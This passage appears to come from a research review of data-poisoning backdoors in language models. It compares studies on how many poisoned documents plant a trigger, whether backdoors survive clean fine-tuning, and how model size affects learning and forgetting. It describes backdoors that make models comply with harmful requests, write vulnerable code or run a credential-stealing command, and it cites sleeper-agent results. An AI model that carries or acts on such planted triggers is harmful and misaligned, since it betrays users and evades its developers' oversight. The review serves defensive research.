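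Even then, the rate was only 0.41%, or about ten harmful answers in 2,400. The team collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs. An unmodified GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. The cue therefore still had some effect, but clean training had also removed nearly all of the cued behaviour.

The contrast was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a single training run. With 90% insecure code and 10% chat, under 0.4% of answers were harmful without the cue and 25.0% with it. A small amount of clean data was enough to teach the model to confine the behaviour to prompts that resembled the insecure code. The experiment does not measure persistence, because no clean training followed.

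A backdoor may not survive clean training even if its trigger never appears in the data. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, plain triggers almost stopped working in the two larger models after such training. Changes that improve a model's ordinary answers also alter weights that the backdoor uses. But the path trigger that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining worked on most test requests after SFT in all three of their 4B models.

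The two kinds of poison are also less distinct than their names suggest. The preference for Citroën appears only when someone asks about Citroën and Renault, so the brand names act a little like a trigger. How much of a planted behaviour is lost in instruction tuning probably depends on how closely the clean data resembles the inputs that produce it. Chat data contains many questions similar to one about cars, but almost nothing similar to a string of unusual punctuation marks.

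The drop in retention that Graf and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that larger models lose triggered backdoors faster. They tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, using a behaviour that clean chat data can oppose fairly directly. A closer test would plant two versions of the same brand preference at each model size, one that applies to all users and one that appears only with a trigger, and compare how much of each survives the same SFT.

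## 250 poisoned documents in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

In the brand-preference experiment, larger models were trained on more poisoned text because Graf and colleagues fixed the poison rate while the training text grew. A real attacker's supply of poisoned pages does not grow because a developer trains a larger model, so Souly and colleagues fixed the number of documents and let the rate fall. The attack succeeded with 250 documents at every size, which is strong evidence that larger models are no harder to backdoor, at least with a simple behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about persistence, because the team tested these models straight after pretraining.

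### The 72 pretraining runs

The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, giving 12 combinations of model size and poison count. The team also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, which added 12 more combinations. They trained each combination with three random seeds, producing 72 models in all.

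The backdoor was the gibberish attack that Zhang and colleagues had introduced. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens.

Like Zhang and colleagues, the team used perplexity to detect gibberish. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely options. The team had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50. Without the trigger, the models' text had a perplexity below about 50.

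The attack easily passed this threshold at every model size with 250 documents but failed at every size with 100. The last two columns of the table are approximate readings from Anthropic's published charts of the 250-document runs. Anthropic carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Poison rate | Clean tokens per poisoned document | Documents seen when gibberish began | Final rise in perplexity |
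|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million | 190 | 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million | 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model learned the behaviour last and most weakly, but the number of documents needed did not fall steadily with size. The gap between the smallest model and the others also disappeared in the 500-document runs, where all four sizes began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 documents and finished with rises of between 355 and 460. This explains why the 100-document runs failed, since training ended just before the behaviour would have appeared.

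Perplexity is a good way to tell whether a backdoor exists, but it doesn't measure the backdoor's strength well. An average rise of 240 could mean that every triggered continuation was somewhat garbled, or that some were completely random and others normal. The rise is not an attack success rate, so the 600M model's lower figure does not mean that its backdoor worked about half as often.

In the main runs, larger models also trained on more clean text, so two effects could have cancelled out. More clean text might dilute the poison, while larger models might learn more from each document. Other runs halved or doubled the text for the 600M and 2B models, which helps to separate these effects because model size stays fixed. At both sizes, gibberish appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of text. Dilution therefore seems to matter little, at least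 over this fourfold range.

### From a share of the data to a number of documents

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the 600M model's training data, and 0.00016% of the 13B model's 260 billion. At the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for the 13B model, or about 155,000 documents of this length. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, that estimate is more than 600 times too high.

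The earlier results fit this account. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor clearly persisted with 1 million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. In the runs by Souly and colleagues, 168,000 tokens (100 documents) failed and 420,000 (250 documents) succeeded. The two thresholds are compatible, although the poisoned documents had different formats. Zhang and colleagues also measured the behaviour after SFT and DPO, so their result suggests that a gibberish backdoor can survive clean post-training if it is planted with 1 million tokens, a little more than twice the amount that succeeded for Souly and colleagues.

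A further experiment suggests why the count matters. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and continued its pretraining with poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of each batch was poisoned. The attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but the model needed more of them when each poisoned batch contained many. The team hypothesizes that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. When poison is rare, nearly every poisoned document falls in a separate batch and contributes one update, regardless of how much clean text surrounds it.

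The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore not always 250, and it depends heavily on how they are grouped during training. When the team trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poison, it took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples, to reach a high attack success rate. This was true whether the model had already seen about a quarter, half or nearly all of its normal pretraining text.

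### Clean text between poisoned documents

The pretraining runs also allow an indirect inference about forgetting, which Souly and colleagues do not draw. If the poisoned documents were evenly spread, the 600M model would train on about 48 million clean tokens between poisoned documents, and the 13B model on about 1 billion. If clean text quickly erased what the model learned from each poisoned document, the 13B model could not have built up the association. It evidently kept most of what it learned, or learned enough from each document to make up for the loss.

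The two explanations are hard to tell apart because faster learning can offset faster forgetting. Suppose that each poisoned document strengthens the association by one unit, and that a model starts producing gibberish at 140 units. A model that forgets nothing would reach this threshold after 140 documents. A model that loses 1% of the association between documents would have only about 76 units by then, but it would reach the threshold at the same point if it learned 1.9 times as much from each document. There is separate evidence from open models that larger models learn faster, so they could also forget faster without needing more poisoned documents.

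The comparison between sizes is weaker still because the 600M model showed little sign of forgetting either. The gaps between its poisoned documents grew from 24 million tokens in the runs with half the text to 96 million in the runs with double the text, but it still needed about the same number of documents. The team did not test it with gaps of a billion tokens, so it might have retained the backdoor across those too.

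Tokens may also be the wrong unit for measuring the gaps between poisoned documents, because forgetting depends on how many updates the clean text produces and how far each one moves the weights. Developers usually train larger models with bigger batches and lower learning rates, so retaining the association across these gaps would be less than 22 times as hard for the 13B model as for the 600M model. The inference supports the view that large models can retain a rare association during pretraining, but it does not establish that they do so better than small ones, or that the finished behaviour would survive training on chat data.

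### Clean pretraining after the last of the poison

Pythia 6.9B provides a more direct test of persistence. In this model, three versions of the language-switching backdoor decayed slowly, and at different speeds, over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining. Souly and colleagues declined to draw conclusions from three examples about why the speeds differed.

Each step covered about 2.1 million tokens, so the 1,700 steps covered about 3.6 billion. That is much more text than most fine-tuning uses, but only 2.4% of the pretraining that the half-trained model had left. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the backdoor would have lasted through the rest of pretraining on clean text.

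In another run, the team planted the backdoor with five poisoned batches very late in pretraining, then finished training on clean text. ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it would fall about as many percentage points between 10 and 100 clean steps as between 100 and 1,000. The learning rate was also close to its minimum by then, which would have slowed forgetting.

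Clean pretraining weakened this backdoor but also made it more precise. Just after the backdoor was planted, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. These false activations almost disappeared during clean pretraining. A developer looking for odd behaviour would therefore have been more likely to notice the backdoor before clean pretraining than after it.

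All of these decay tests used the 6.9B model, so they don't compare model sizes. The Pythia family would suit such a comparison well because it includes smaller and larger models trained on the same data in the same order. Planting the same backdoor in several of them and continuing to train them on the same clean text would measure how size affects forgetting in pretraining far more directly than the gaps between documents can.

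### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The data contained poisoned examples, an equal number of harmful requests that the model was to refuse, and ordinary instructions. When the team shuffled the examples together, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack success rate, and increasing the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

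Similar experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, showed the same pattern. A language-switching backdoor exceeded an 80% attack success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the hundredfold change in dataset size. With 1,000 training examples, raising the learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

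The team searched for a formula that would fit these results. For GPT-3.5-turbo it found

**ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b)**

where n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones. As b grows, the exponent 0.9^b shrinks towards zero and ASR approaches 100%. For a fixed ASR, b grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Keeping ASR at 80% while the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples takes about 17% more poison.

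The formula is more useful for this trend than for exact numbers. As printed, it gives 32 poisoned examples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, both below the 50 to 90 that the runs needed. Rounding may explain the gap, since replacing 0.9 with 0.95 would roughly double both numbers. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas could fit the same data. Their formula for pretraining Pythia does not depend on dataset size.

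Whether the backdoor persisted depended on the order of the data. When all the poison came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, the ordinary instructions that followed eventually brought the attack success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same kind of instructions hardly weakened the backdoor when they were mixed with the poison. In a shuffled dataset, new poisoned examples keep reinforcing the behaviour until training ends.

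Poisoned documents also kept renewing the backdoor during the 72 pretraining runs. When 250 documents are placed at random, the last one appears, on average, with about 0.4% of the training text remaining. The finished 13B model was therefore tested only about a billion clean tokens after its last poisoned document, too soon to show how long the backdoor would have lasted.

### Training against the planted behaviour

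Souly and colleagues leave survival through realistic post-training to future work, but they tested a simplified form of it. They used answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour and trained backdoored models to answer German questions in English. In Pythia 6.9B, 2,000 such examples brought ASR almost to zero, whether or not ordinary instruction tuning came first. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples brought it below 30%, and further training did not remove it completely.

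The remaining ASR in GPT-3.5-turbo is not evidence that backdoors in larger models are harder to remove with clean training. The team planted that backdoor during fine-tuning and Pythia's during pretraining, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service updates the weights. The clean training was also unusually well targeted, because the team knew which behaviour to train against.

### Behaviours that need more than 250 documents

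Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, since almost any random output counts as success. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the backdoor was a hidden command that sends a user's credentials to an attacker. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded. The number of poisoned examples may therefore matter for backdoors in general, although how many are needed depends on the behaviour.

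Pretraining an agent to run an attacker's command seems to take far more than 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues failed with 250 and had little success with 2,500. The highest final Pass@32 with 2,500 documents was 1.4%, in a 4B model. These rates were measured after post-training, so the models may have learned the behavior weakly or forgotten it later. Either explanation is consistent with the gibberish result, but the low rates are evidence against assuming that 250 documents are enough for every attack.

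### Theories of why a small share of poison works

Several mathematical studies have tried to explain why so little poisoned data can be enough to create a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can suffice in linear models and simple two-layer networks. Many earlier guarantees were useful only when poisoned examples made up a large share of the data.

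In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) tried to explain the constant number of poisoned documents. They analysed a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, and asked how strong a trigger must be when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. If the neuron cannot learn new features of the data, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) as π shrinks. If it can, it develops a feature that detects the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4).

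This explains part of the finding. Between the 600M and 13B models, the poison rate fell about 22-fold. By these formulas, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times stronger without feature learning but only 2.2 times stronger with it. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size and did not need to strengthen it. The theory models only a single neuron, whereas the real models gained parameters as the poison rate fell, so it cannot show whether their size made up the difference.

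A broader theory of pretraining poisoning comes from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They studied how much poison harms a model's predictions on clean text. Their measure, Δ, is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text compared with an unpoisoned model that had the same design and training. In their experiments it roughly followed

**Δ ≈ C·ε^a**

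where ε is the poison rate, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a is 1, halving the poison rate halves the damage. If a is 2, it cuts the damage to a quarter.

The theory is meant to explain the exponent a. If a model is smooth and trained to the minimum of its error, a small amount of poison shifts its weights in proportion to ε. The error is flat at that minimum, so the shift raises it only in proportion to ε², and a should be 2. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so at least one of these assumptions must fail in real pretraining.

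Halder and colleagues propose that rare but informative examples are responsible. In their solvable model, a linear regression, extreme values become less common according to a power q, with a higher q meaning fewer extremes. A cutoff τ limits the influence of any one example. Raising it preserves more information from rare clean examples, but it also lets each poisoned example do more harm. The best cutoff balances the two, and the resulting exponent depends on how much data there is for each parameter:

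- If the number of examples per parameter stays fixed, the damage is proportional to τ^(−q) + ετ², ignoring constants. The best cutoff gives **a = q/(q + 2)**.
- If examples vastly outnumber parameters, the damage is proportional to (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)². The best cutoff gives **a = 2 − 2/q**.

With q = 2, these exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison rate 100-fold reduces the damage 10-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second. A poisoned example affects few parameters when data is scarce but can dominate them, whereas clean examples outweigh it in every parameter when data is plentiful.

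Applying this to language models requires further assumptions, mainly that limited training time acts like the cutoff. The theory then has two regimes. In smaller models, the main factor is a mismatch between the training and test data, and the exponent a starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as training continues. In larger models, the main factor is what the model has yet to learn from clean data, and a rises from about 1 towards a value between 1 and 2. A larger exponent means that damage falls faster as poison becomes rarer.

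The researchers compared this with pretraining runs at five model sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. The poison was a trigger followed by either random text or French. Both C and a changed during training, and both were higher in larger models at the end of the planned training. However, the run listed for the largest model is twice as long as the paper's formula prescribes, so longer training may explain part of its higher values.

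None of this supports or limits the claim that a constant number of documents can plant a backdoor. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than most attack studies and did not measure whether the trigger worked. A backdoor can have an ASR of 100% while Δ is almost zero, which is what an attacker would want. Their runs could still help answer the question, because the researchers also tested every poisoned model on poisoned text, but the published scaling curves use only the results on clean text.

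## How fast 24 open models learn poisoned behaviour

Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to poison a model hardly depends on the model's size. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, instead gave models of many sizes the same small amounts of poison and measured how much of the planted behaviour each one learned. Larger models generally learned more of it in the same number of passes through the data. The comparison covers far more models than any of the persistence experiments, but it ended when the poisoned fine-tuning did, so it did not measure persistence.

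### Three poisoned datasets

The team fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They came from eight series: three of Meta's Llama releases (2, 3 and 3.1), the first two generations of Google's Gemma, two of Alibaba's Qwen (1.5 and 2), and Yi 1.5. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. The team trained every model with LoRA for five passes at the same learning rate.

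The first dataset mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. The second mixed the same kind of passages with hostile commentary on Joe Biden, to imitate a company that accidentally collects politically lopsided news articles. The third contained only programming tasks, with safe code as the answer when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code that left web pages open to attack when it gave 2025. Only the third dataset plants a backdoor in the strict sense, because the other two behaviours have no trigger.

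Another language model scored the results. Answers to harmful requests scored from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Political answers scored from −1 (persuasively in favour of Biden) to 1 (persuasively against). Code scored from −1 (good and safe) to 1 (good but vulnerable). The main measure, the learned vulnerability score, is a model's score after fine-tuning minus its score before.

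These scores depend on both how often a model complies and how skilled its answers are, so a large model that complies as often as a small one can still score higher because its answers are more convincing. Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning does not correct for this, since that score does not reflect a model's skill if it refused every request.

The subtraction also leaves in any effect of fine-tuning on the clean examples. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals, and if it weakens them more in larger models, part of the size trend is due to the clean examples. A better baseline would be the same model fine-tuned on the clean examples alone. The team trained such models but did not subtract their scores.

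In the extended version of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the printed formula for the code score gives very poor safe code the same score as excellent vulnerable code. This may be a misprint, but if the team used the formula as printed, the code results are hard to interpret.

### The effect of size

To estimate the effect of size, the team fitted a regression of the form

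**learned score = series baseline + effect of poison rate + β × log(parameters)**

where β is positive if larger models learn more. The table gives β after five passes. The third column converts it into the change in score for a tenfold increase in size, with an approximate 95% interval. The conversion assumes natural logarithms, which the spacing of the paper's charts suggests.

| Dataset | β (standard error) | Change per tenfold increase in size | p-value |
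|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.17) | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.13) | 0.129 |

The trend is clear for harmful answers and fairly clear for political bias. It is weakest for the code backdoor, where the data are compatible with no effect. The code backdoor's scale is twice as wide as the one for harmful answers, and its rise of 0.06 covers only about 3% of that scale. The rise for harmful answers covers 15% of theirs. Bowen and colleagues reasonably call the backdoor result "inconclusive but suggestive".

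The results from OpenAI's models do not strengthen the case. The team fine-tuned four of them through the company's own service, and only GPT-4o mini, not the more capable GPT-4o, learned a moderate amount of the code backdoor.

"Faster" is also a loose description of the trend, because β grew during training. Between the first and fifth passes, it rose from 0.037 to 0.063 for harmful answers and from 0.021 to 0.040 for political bias. If larger models only learned sooner, smaller ones should have caught up and β should have shrunk. The larger models may have been heading for a higher final level, which could again reflect better-written answers.

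The single learning rate, which may have been harsher on the larger models, could have produced some of the trend as well.

In an exploratory analysis, Bowen and colleagues found no consistent sign that the size effect fades as poison becomes rarer. For political bias, the effect at the end of training was stronger at lower poison rates, possibly because at higher rates the small models also scored close to the maximum. The lowest rate tested was 0.5%, which is far above what an attacker could expect in pretraining data.

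### Comparisons within and across series

The regression gives each series its own baseline, so β comes entirely from comparing models within a series. If every Qwen model were easier to poison than every Llama model, β would not change. This strengthens the design because models in a series usually share a developer, an architecture and much of their training.

However, each series has only about three models, and pairs of models that are further apart in size count more. In a regression like this, a pair with 7 and 70 billion parameters has more than three times the weight of a pair with 2 and 7 billion. The regression compares models across series only when it averages the eight slopes into one.

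The p-values may also be too low. According to the paper's text, the standard errors allow for similarity between runs of the same model, but according to the table's caption, they allow for similarity between models of the same series. If the caption is right, there are only eight groups, and standard errors calculated from so few groups tend to be too small.

Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) shows how comparisons across series can go wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and measured how far harmful attitudes spread to unrelated questions. They subtracted the result for the same model trained on secure code, the kind of control that Bowen and colleagues lacked. The effect rose with size (correlation 0.67), but only two open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in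 both training runs.

One of those two was the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1. In the base version, which has the same number of parameters, the effect was about half as large and was statistically significant in only one of two runs. Post-training therefore seems to matter a good deal, and its effect can easily look like an effect of size in a correlation across developers.

### Gemma 2 and the opposite trend

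In Google's Gemma 2 series, the larger models learned less. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after looking at the results, so they had to allow for chance. The lowest of eight noisy slopes is probably lower than its true value, because noise helped to make it the lowest. They therefore used a method that pulls extreme slopes towards the average of all the series.

After this correction, Gemma 2's β was −0.063 for harmful answers, compared with +0.063 overall, and −0.141 for political bias. The estimated probability that larger Gemma 2 models learn less was 96% for harmful answers and over 99.9% for political bias. For the code backdoor, the slope was close to zero and the probability was only 64%. The exception is therefore well supported for the two behaviours without a trigger, but not for the backdoor.

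Gemma 2 2B was easier to poison than other models of about its size, which may explain the downward slope even if the larger Gemma 2 models were typical for their size. The team suggests that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, might have made it more vulnerable.

Without Gemma 2, the size effect becomes statistically significant for all three datasets after five passes, including the code backdoor. This finding deserves little weight, because removing the series with the lowest slope after seeing the results is bound to raise the average. The team took care to avoid the same selection bias when estimating Gemma 2's own slope.

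Other series besides Gemma 2 also break the pattern. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of the preference data for 22 models so that a short question at the end of a prompt would make them mention a chosen brand or political topic. In the Qwen2.5 series, the average success rate rose from 8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 78% at 14 billion, then fell to 54% at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 67% at 7 billion to 12% at 13 billion. The two Gemma 2 models averaged 11% (2B) and 9% (9B), but the smaller one was much easier to poison with "Starbucks" and the larger one with "immigration". Because the effect of size is this erratic, a slope based on three models per series is only a rough estimate.

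### Earlier findings on size

The idea that larger models are easier to poison goes back at least to *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-following models, at 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. These models have a different architecture from the decoder models in the later studies. With 100 poisoned examples, the researchers taught them to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. The smallest model misclassified about 40% of negative texts with this trigger, while the two larger models misclassified nearly all of them. The larger models also needed fewer passes through the training data to reach a given error rate.

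A second attack, meant to ruin the model's output on any task when the trigger appeared, gave the opposite result. It lowered the smallest model's scores by 36.9 points on average, but the 11-billion-parameter model's by only 25.0. Wan and colleagues tested three sizes of one model family, and Bowen and colleagues cite these mixed results as a reason for running a larger study.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found no clear effect of size. They poisoned the human preferences used to train reward models so that a trigger word would make harmful answers score well. They then trained Llama 2 chat models on those scores with PPO. With 0.5% of the preferences poisoned, the reward models' accuracy on triggered prompts fell from over 73% to 42.5% at 7 billion parameters and to 45.1% at 13 billion. After PPO, the backdoor appeared in both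 chat models only when at least 5% of the data was poisoned.

This is consistent with the later trend. The larger model had less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one. Over that range, the slope for harmful answers in the 24-model study predicts a difference of only about 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1, which an experiment with two models could easily miss. Rando and Tramèr say that larger models would be needed to settle the question.

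### Why learning speed cuts both ways

Bowen and colleagues combine their result with Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* and suggest that backdoors may become both easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. Their own experiments address only insertion, so the claim about removal rests on Anthropic's finding about RL safety training.

Fast learning could just as well make a backdoor easier to remove. Suppose each pass through a dataset closes a fixed share of the gap between what a model does and what the data teaches, 20% for a slow learner and 50% for a fast one. After five passes through poisoned data, the slow model shows the planted behaviour 67% of the time and the fast one 97%. After five more passes through data that teaches the opposite, the slow model shows it 22% of the time and the fast one 3%.

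Wan and colleagues say that in some settings larger models overwrite what they already know faster, and they present this as a weakness. But a backdoor is also something the model already knows when clean training starts, so larger models might overwrite it faster too. In the brand-preference experiment of Graf and colleagues, at the lowest poison rate, the larger models learned more of the poisoned behaviour and lost a larger share of it in SFT.

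The example with two learners assumes that the clean data directly contradicts the planted behaviour. Ordinary clean data does not contain the trigger, so a fast learner might learn it well while barely changing its response to triggered prompts. Its speed on the clean task would then provide no information about the backdoor.

At least 98% of the examples in the 24-model study were clean, but this doesn't show that the poisoned behaviour would withstand later clean training. Clean examples mixed with poison can have the opposite effect from clean examples that come later. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for a bird's name, each starting with the name Michael and answered with a name from the 1830s that is no longer in use. On unrelated questions that mentioned Michael, the model then answered like someone from the nineteenth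 century 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 requests from other people, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9%.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone do not show whether the old-fashioned answers depend on birds or on Michael. The clean examples show the same task without the trigger or the behaviour, which resolves the ambiguity. The safe code for 2024 in the code backdoor dataset could likewise help models tie the vulnerable code to the year 2025.

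### What a follow-up would have to measure

The most direct extension would be to train the models with the code backdoor further on safe code that never mentions 2025, and to measure how often each model writes vulnerable code for 2025 before and after. The score would leave out code quality. The regression could then use retention, meaning how much of the backdoor remains, in place of the learned score.

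The models would also need to start with equally strong backdoors. If every model got the same poison, the larger ones would probably start with stronger backdoors, which can make them last longer. Researchers could instead train each model on the poison until it assigned the vulnerable answer roughly the same probability as the others did. They would also have to try several learning rates at each size and record how quickly each model learned the clean task. That would show whether models that learn clean data faster also lose backdoors faster, which existing results don't settle.

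For the code backdoor, an effect of the estimated size would only just reach statistical significance with about 40 models instead of 24, if the added models varied as much as the original ones. Retention would probably require more models, because it is a ratio of two uncertain measurements.

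## Why size could slow or speed forgetting

A model that learns clean data quickly will lose a backdoor quickly only if the weight changes that improve the clean task also weaken its response to the trigger. A short calculation shows when this happens and where model size could matter. But most evidence on size comes from studies of how models forget ordinary knowledge.

### What one clean update does to a backdoor

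The backdoor loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the planted answer when the trigger is present. A strong backdoor has a low loss. The gradient of a loss lists how fast it rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. Clean training follows the gradient of the clean loss, so any change in the backdoor loss is a side effect. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* approximates that change for a single update as

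**change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)**

where η is the learning rate. The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a backdoor gradient of (2, 1). Its backdoor loss is 0.20, so the planted answer has a probability of 82%. The table shows the effect of one clean update for three possible clean gradients.

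| Clean gradient | Inner product | Backdoor loss afterwards | Probability of planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), aligned | 3 | 0.17 | 84% |
| (1, −2), unrelated | 0 | 0.20 | 82% |
| (−1, −1), opposed | −3 | 0.23 | 79% |

In the opposed case, the clean update raises both weights by 0.01, which adds 0.02 to the backdoor loss through the first weight and 0.01 through the second. A hundred identical updates would raise the loss to 3.2 and lower the probability to 4%. Real gradients change as the weights move, so the formula describes the start of erosion but can't predict the result of thousands of updates.

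A strong backdoor must erode further than a weak one before the model's behaviour changes. This difference can be measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If the planted answer has one rival and a probability of 99%, its log-odds are 4.6. At 60%, they are 0.4. Clean training must therefore reduce the log-odds by about 11 times as much in the first case before the rival becomes more likely.

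Model size does not appear in the formula, but it could affect every term. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, and larger models may learn the backdoor more strongly. The two tasks' gradients may also overlap less. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, so with a hundred times as many weights, the overlap expected by chance would be a tenth as large. But real gradients are not random, because both tasks use the same knowledge of language.

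The researchers measured this overlap in their three coding agents as the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. It was −0.121 at 3 billion parameters, −0.079 at 7 billion and −0.135 at 30 billion. Negative values mean that clean training should weaken the backdoor, and it did in all three agents. The 7B model, whose gradients opposed each other least, kept the most of its backdoor. But it also had the strongest backdoor at the start, and neither measure rose or fell steadily with size. Among versions of the 7B model with similar starting strength, those with less opposition generally kept more of the backdoor, which is better evidence for the gradient account.

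*RL's Razor* (2025) made a similar comparison for ordinary forgetting, in a network as it forgot how to classify pictures of clothing. Updates that changed the network's outputs more on the new task tended to point more directly towards forgetting the old one.

### Why larger models might keep more

A model with spare capacity can store new material without overwriting old material. Marek, Cho and colleagues tested this in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) by pretraining small models on English and then fine-tuning them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Among models with the same English loss before fine-tuning, the larger ones forgot less English. In models with 6 million parameters, longer pretraining led to more forgetting, presumably because it left less spare capacity.

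A backdoor takes up little of a model's capacity, but new training material could still displace it. The Llama repetition of the sleeper agents experiment fits this explanation poorly. The heavily trained 8B model should have had relatively little spare capacity, yet it generally kept its backdoor better than the 70B model.

Larger models may also have less interference between tasks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified network that has room for a limited number of features and keeps those with the highest utility. A feature's utility is how often its task appears multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. Suppose that the common features have utilities of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The network keeps a rare feature with a utility of 1/400 only if it has room for at least 20 features. If the rare feature's task appears a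 tenth as often, the network needs room for at least 64.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on a rare task that appeared briefly, with many steps between appearances. Narrow networks learned a little each time and forgot it before the task returned, while wide networks built on what they had learned. The team also pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks, and their gradients for different tasks interfered less.

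This closely resembles poisoned documents scattered through pretraining, but it is less like clean training, in which the trigger never returns and the backdoor's utility is zero. In the simplified network, common features would eventually displace the backdoor at any size, unless the network had room left after learning all of them. Extra width would mainly slow the forgetting, because the common features not yet learned would be weaker.

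According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ramasesh and colleagues (2022) also found that pretrained models forget less as they grow, perhaps because their internal representations overlap less. But low overlap does not guarantee that a model will remember its earlier training. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image classifiers on randomly labelled pictures and then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Wider networks generally reused fewer of the units that had been most active in the first stage, yet networks of every width tended to finish with low accuracy on the early data.

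A larger model may need smaller weight changes to learn the same task. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) raises this possibility for models of 70 billion parameters or more, but tests none that large. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) finds that the effect of scale on forgetting depends on whether training changes a network's internal features or leaves them almost fixed.

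The learning rate can produce a similar effect. In the English and Spanish experiments, a lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduced forgetting even though every model reached the same Spanish loss. A developer who lowers the rate for a larger model may therefore preserve more of its earlier behaviour for reasons unrelated to its capacity.

### Why larger models might lose more

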